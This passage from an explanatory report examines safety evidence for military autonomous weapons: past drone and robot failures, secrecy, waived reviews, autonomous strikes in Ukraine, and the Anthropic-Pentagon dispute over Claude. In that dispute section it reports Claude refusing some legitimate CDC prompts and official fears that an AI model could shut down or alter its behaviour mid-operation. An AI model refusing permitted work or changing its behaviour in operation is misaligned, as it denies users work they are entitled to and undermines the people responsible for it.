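| Missing evidence | Euro Hawk (construction documents, collision avoidance); Triton (airspace safety standards) | SWORDS (no convincing evidence that the turret was fixed); South African gun (unreported failure abroad) |
| Edge conditions | Watchkeeper, November 2015 (bad weather) and February 2017 (ice) | None established |
| Uncontained failure | None | South African gun (possibly no end-stops); towed drone boat (live engine); Anvil test (fire) |
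| Operator interface | None | Watchkeeper, March 2017 (complexity and training); drone boats (unspecified human error) |
| Ordinary engineering faults | South African gun (pin); SWORDS (turret movement); Watchkeeper, March 2017 (computer failure); drone boats (links between programs) | Watchkeeper, November 2015 (software flaws) |

The 2018 Watchkeeper crash is omitted because saying that the aircraft landed too far along the runway doesn't explain the accident. The Patriot shootings of 2003, which also led to a restriction, would belong mainly under operator interface.

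Learned software does not appear in the public record as a cause of any of these systems' problems. Euro Hawk, Triton, Watchkeeper, SWORDS and the South African gun all date from before neural networks were common in military equipment, and a soldier controlled SWORDS directly. The 2025 drone boats are the only systems in the table likely to have used learned components, for example to recognise other vessels, but their reported failures were in the communication between programs.

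This is weak evidence that learned software is safe. Few armed forces have used it for long where it could kill anyone, and the best-known trials had strong safeguards, such as the safety pilot and automatic limits on the X-62A. People outside government do not know how many hours such systems have run or how many mistakes their supervisors caught, so they cannot calculate a failure rate.

The cases show that learned software adds to the older problems without replacing them. A patrol vehicle with a perfect detector could still have a loose wire in its turret, and a safety team that spent all its time on neural networks could miss the pin that lets the gun swing towards the guardhouse.

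### What secrecy and quiet cancellation hide

The British public learned about the Watchkeeper crashes slowly. The Ministry of Defence did not announce the two losses of early 2017 when they happened, and in November journalists were still asking why. The inquiry reports came out in April 2019, more than two years after the first of those crashes. The report on the drone that hit a tree near a school became public only through a Freedom of Information Act request, which the Ministry of Defence (2019) answered 13 months after the crash.

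South Africa was more secretive. Lekota had told parliament that the investigation would be open. By January 2008 the board had finished its report but the government had not published it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). It was still unpublished under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, who told parliament that the matter was sensitive and that the chief of the defence force would brief her in person if she asked, as Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* recounts. An opposition member pointed out that the gun also had fixed safety pins to limit where it could fire, and asked who was responsible, a question the full report might have settled.

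Governments sometimes withhold information from their own auditors too. In November 2011 the German military refused to answer the Federal Audit Office's questions about Euro Hawk. The military had known about the civil certification requirement since 2008 and about fundamental problems since the summer of 2011. An honest answer might have ended the project 18 months earlier.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who reads that ice makes a drone stall, or that a boat stops when its software gets conflicting commands, learns a way to defeat that system. But a ministry can usually publish the type of failure and the lesson without giving the exact conditions. It is harder to justify hiding an accident altogether, especially from people who live under the flight path.

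Cancelling a system on budget grounds can hide its safety problems. Proving that a system is safe costs money, so a gap in the evidence usually raises the price, and officials can then truthfully say that the system was too expensive. Germany's defence ministry told reporters that Triton had become "significantly more expensive", and the doubts about airspace safety emerged only in the reporting around the decision. The official reason for Watchkeeper's retirement does not mention its crashes, and outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced the decision.

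The public record is lopsided because it consists mostly of large, expensive or unarmed systems from countries with inquisitive parliaments and newspapers, and of accidents that people could see or film. A weapon that reviewers rejected at the design stage would cause no accident and probably wouldn't be announced, even though its rejection would be the best evidence that certification works. Without a public count of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon's senior review is strict or a formality.

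Secrecy between manufacturers and users can be more dangerous than secrecy towards the public. When the pin broke on a gun of the same type in another country, a warning would have given South Africa a reason to inspect its 48 guns. Inspectors who knew to check the pins could have found sheared ones before the exercise at Lohatla, as they did in ten of the guns afterwards.

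## Fielding a system without a complete safety case

A weapon can be fielded with an incomplete safety case if the officials who approve weapons make an exception. They can accept an unmeasured risk, waive a review, or let troops use the system in combat and classify that use as a test. The usual reason is urgency. A commander who is losing sentries at the gate may prefer a patrol vehicle with 300 failure-free trials to no vehicle, even if the safety team wanted 30,000 trials.

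### Prototypes, demonstrations and deadlines

American forces have used unfinished systems in war for decades. In 1991 the US Air Force sent two Joint STARS radar aircraft to the Gulf War while they were still in development, where they successfully tracked Iraqi columns. The Predator drone began in 1994 as a technology demonstration, which spared it many of the usual acquisition steps, and it was flying over Bosnia a year later. In autumn 2001 the Pentagon's test office judged the Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in rain. Armed Predators fired missiles in Afghanistan that autumn, and the Air Force kept the drone in service until 2018.

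People chose the Predator's targets, so its poor performance in rain mostly endangered the drone and its mission. If rain interferes with an autonomous weapon's target selection, the weapon may attack the wrong people.

An autonomous weapon needs the Pentagon's senior review before troops use it in operations, even if it is labeled a prototype, though experiments are exempt. Officials can waive the review in urgent cases, but no waiver seems to have become public. Outsiders therefore can't judge how urgent the need was in any waived case or what evidence the weapon lacked.

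Deadlines also create urgency. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Earlier deadlines cover robotics career fields, talks with Congress about new powers, and the choice of a commander. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

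None of those milestones requires a drone to pass a test. That is reasonable for a headquarters, and each weapon still needs its own approvals. But the people who grant those approvals will know when the command is supposed to be working, and nobody can know yet whether the evidence will be ready by then.

### Cuts to the test office

The office that criticised the Predator has since lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive, and to stop using contractors. He argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The budget request the Pentagon published in 2026 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

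The individual services run most operational tests, so the number of trials may not fall, but independent scrutiny probably will. Someone has to check whether 30,000 video frames amount to 30,000 independent trials, and whether the testers tried any camouflage. The services' own testers can check, but they work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Hegseth may be right that some of the central test office's work was redundant. Counting the serious problems that only that office caught would test his claim, but no such count appears to be public.

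The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would increase the office's workload. According to the Arms Control Association, the office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". If Congress accepted both that duty and the budget cut, a much smaller staff would have to check some of the evidence that is most difficult to assess in this field.

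### The Ukrainian test of 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. In June 2026 New Scientist reported his claim that the company's drones had killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to attack them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones cut their communications link, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", and used onboard software to find and attack targets in a chosen area. He told New Scientist that "everything it sees will be killed", according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The company has not repeated the test.

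The company inferred that its drones had killed Russian soldiers. The drones sent back no video, but piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The company may well be right, but artillery or another unit's drones could have killed them on such a busy part of the front. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The claim that the drones chose their own targets also depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. If he described them correctly, they were autonomous weapons under the US definition.

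A weapon that attacks everything it recognises can be safe only if nobody but legitimate targets is in the area. The patrol vehicle's team would make a similar argument about its zone, but that zone would be fenced. Kokhanovskyy doesn't explain in published remarks how anyone ruled out the presence of civilians, Ukrainian scouts or soldiers trying to surrender.

The test also produced very little evidence about safety. Without recordings, nobody can count the drones' mistakes. Even ten attacks without a mistake would show only, with 95% confidence, that the drones make mistakes in fewer than about 26% of attacks.

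### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for contact with an operator. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it was trained to attack.

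An operator apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a target such as a propane tank, but the drone never reached one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Experts believe the resulting deaths were the first that Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

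The three deaths are well established, and the missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It is less certain that the drone could choose a target. A cruise missile can also follow stored terrain images without a radio link, so that claim depends on the drone's code, which Ukrainian officials and experts described. They have expertise and access to the wreckage, but they belong to one side in the war. Reporters saw the computers from two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.

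Even if the experts are right about the code, it is debatable whether the drone counts as autonomous under the American definitions. It resembles a semi-autonomous missile if the operator chose one petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it, but it was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across.

The accident seems to have been a navigation failure, so a more accurate target detector might not have saved anyone. The attack might have been at least as deadly if the drone had flown correctly, because an exploding propane tank can also kill people at a petrol station. A safety case for this drone would have needed evidence that it could avoid buildings and that no civilians would be near the target. A pilot watching a video link might have noticed the people and turned away.

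Both countries call this kind of use testing. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, with no reported deaths so far. The people at the petrol station did not have the protection of a test range, where officials decide who may be present and can stop the trial.

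### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its large language model, Claude, out of autonomous weapons. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or carry out tasks. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

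According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

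The Pentagon mainly argued that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. By his account, Anthropic said in December that officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to its limits.

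Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In March he formally designated it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

The courts have disagreed. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other designation, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company could not alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She added that the department could choose another supplier. Axios'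 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the remaining designation two to one, which kept Anthropic out of military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The court ruled that the defense secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision.

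Neither court had to decide whether Claude was safe enough to control a weapon, and the public record appears to contain no error rate for that use. In safety case terms, Anthropic was limiting its product's operating domain, as manufacturers routinely do, while the Pentagon was defending its right to decide which risks to accept. Military officials are the right people to accept military risks, but they can't judge those risks properly without the maker's evidence about how the product fails.

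The majority's worry about shutdowns is legitimate, because software that refuses an order in combat can get soldiers killed. The court record has one mild example of unwanted refusals, from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Testers can check for such refusals before they approve a model, just as they check whether it selects wrong targets.

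The June 2026 memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, orders agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the government uses their AI. Two former Pentagon officials interviewed in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) traced this order to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum allows limited waivers for pressing needs, so urgency can override a ban on a supplier as well as a safety review. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

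The rule could also make evidence harder to get. A company that believes its software isn't ready for a weapon can still warn the buyer, but it risks losing the contract if it turns the warning into a binding limit.

### Whether delay costs lives

The strongest reason to field an unproven system is that people can also die while waiting for it. In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could withstand mines. The Pentagon didn't make them a top priority until 2007, and in the meantime roadside bombs kept killing troops in less protected vehicles. Buying the new vehicles quickly also led to soldiers' deaths, because some were top-heavy and rolled over. Even so, it is hard to argue that the Marines should have waited longer.

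The same reasoning can apply to the patrol vehicle, but only if it makes few enough mistakes. Suppose the base's ten vehicles would save two soldiers who would otherwise die at the gate in the next 60 days, and would make 30,000 decisions about whether to fire in that time. If each wrong shot kills one person, the vehicles save lives overall only if they make fewer than two such errors, which is a rate below one in 15,000 decisions. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 45,000 trials without an error.

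Only 300 trials without an error do not rule out a vehicle being wrong once in 100 decisions. At that rate, it would fire 300 wrong shots in 60 days. The true rate might be far lower, but the commander would be guessing. Having a guard approve each shot and using concrete blocks to slow traffic might give the soldiers much of the same protection at far less risk.

Urgency justifies accepting weaker evidence when the likely benefit is large and the possible harm is limited, but a commander can't judge the size of either from urgency alone.

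### Whether cheap weapons need less assurance

Supporters of mass-produced drones argue that armies shouldn't test a throwaway weapon as thoroughly as a fighter jet. This makes sense when a failure destroys only the weapon. If one in 20 cheap scouting drones crashes in an empty field, the army can replace it.

Fielding a system without a complete safety case doesn't work for failures that kill bystanders. The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was cheap, but three people died. Ukrainian officials also said some of the Russian AI drones failed to detonate, and an unexploded warhead in a city endangers whoever finds it.

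Cheap weapons can also do more harm in total because armies use so many of them. If each of 10,000 drones has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting the wrong people, an army that launches them all should expect ten such attacks. An army that launches 100 expensive missiles with the same chance of error would probably have none. Large numbers also make testing more affordable per weapon. Every drone runs the same software, so one test programme can cover them all. A $3 million programme adds only $300 to the price of each drone, compared with $30,000 for each missile.

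Fielding a drone with less safety assurance is easier to defend if it has a small warhead and a short range and operates where there are no civilians, but a low price adds little to the justification.

### Whether people and older weapons do worse

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that it is unfair to demand near-perfection from a robot when armies already accept sentries who shoot the wrong people, artillery shells that miss, and landmines that go off under soldiers and children alike. They have a point if the robot makes fewer mistakes than the sentries it would replace.

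Human control doesn't guarantee restraint either. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots had deliberately attacked civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Software not programmed to target civilians might have killed fewer of them, though the same commanders could program it to attack them.

But the figures for such a comparison are often missing. In the Ukrainian test, it isn't clear how well the drones chose targets compared with ordinary pilots. The drone at the petrol station might look better than an unguided rocket but worse than a careful pilot with a camera, so supporters can get the answer they want by picking a bad enough alternative. Landmines are an especially weak standard, since civilians make up most of their recorded casualties and most countries have banned the anti-personnel type.

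### What bystanders and whole fleets stand to lose

Soldiers in the mine-resistant vehicles risked a rollover, but the vehicles also protected them. A driver who passes the patrol vehicle's gate may be put at risk without getting any protection in return. Before a US official accepts a serious risk, the weapon's future users have a say, but nobody represents the driver in that decision.

Civilians never consent to the use of ordinary weapons near them either, so this objection can't rule out autonomous weapons without ruling out ordinary ones too. The law of war permits some incidental harm to civilians if it isn't excessive compared with the expected military advantage. But an attacker who doesn't know how often a weapon hits the wrong people will struggle to make that comparison. The objection is therefore strongest where there are many civilians and little evidence of how the weapon performs,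 as in Zaporizhzhia.

It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that criminal law depends on a person's intent, while the operators of the Russian drone had chosen a type of target and never saw the victims. He thinks states need a treaty, and companies that build unpredictable weapons should be liable for the harm those weapons cause. Others reply that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for it. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, without deciding whether these would be binding.

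Shared software can also make many machines fail at once, as happened in 2025 to more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software. Nobody died, but a similar fault in armed machines during an attack could disarm a base or start many wrongful engagements within seconds.

One correction can also repair the whole fleet, whereas an army has to retrain its sentries one by one, but this helps only if somebody notices the fault and can still reach the machines. Drones that have cut their radio links can't receive a correction or an order to stop. An army could reduce the danger by installing new software on one or two machines first and limiting how many operate without a link at once.

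### Whether exceptions become permanent

Opponents also fear that emergency measures will remain in place after the emergency ends. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that troops may come to see removing the human as a practical necessity before policymakers have settled the rules.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether such exceptions last. Kokhanovskyy's company ran its test once, and a Ukrainian commander told reporters that his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones. Yet two years later both armies were testing weapons that choose their own targets. The Predator stayed in service for 17 years after its bad test report and became one of the most useful aircraft the Air Force had, so an exception that lasts isn't always a mistake. The US Army, by contrast, never expanded its use of the armed SWORDS robots it had sent to Iraq.

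A waiver is more likely to last if nobody has to renew it. Officials could give each waiver an end date, cap the number of weapons it covers, and require the unit to record every decision to fire. For the patrol vehicles, the waiver might cover one gate for 60 days and require a guard to approve each shot. If the team hadn't checked the recordings by the end of the 60 days, the guns would be disarmed until it had.
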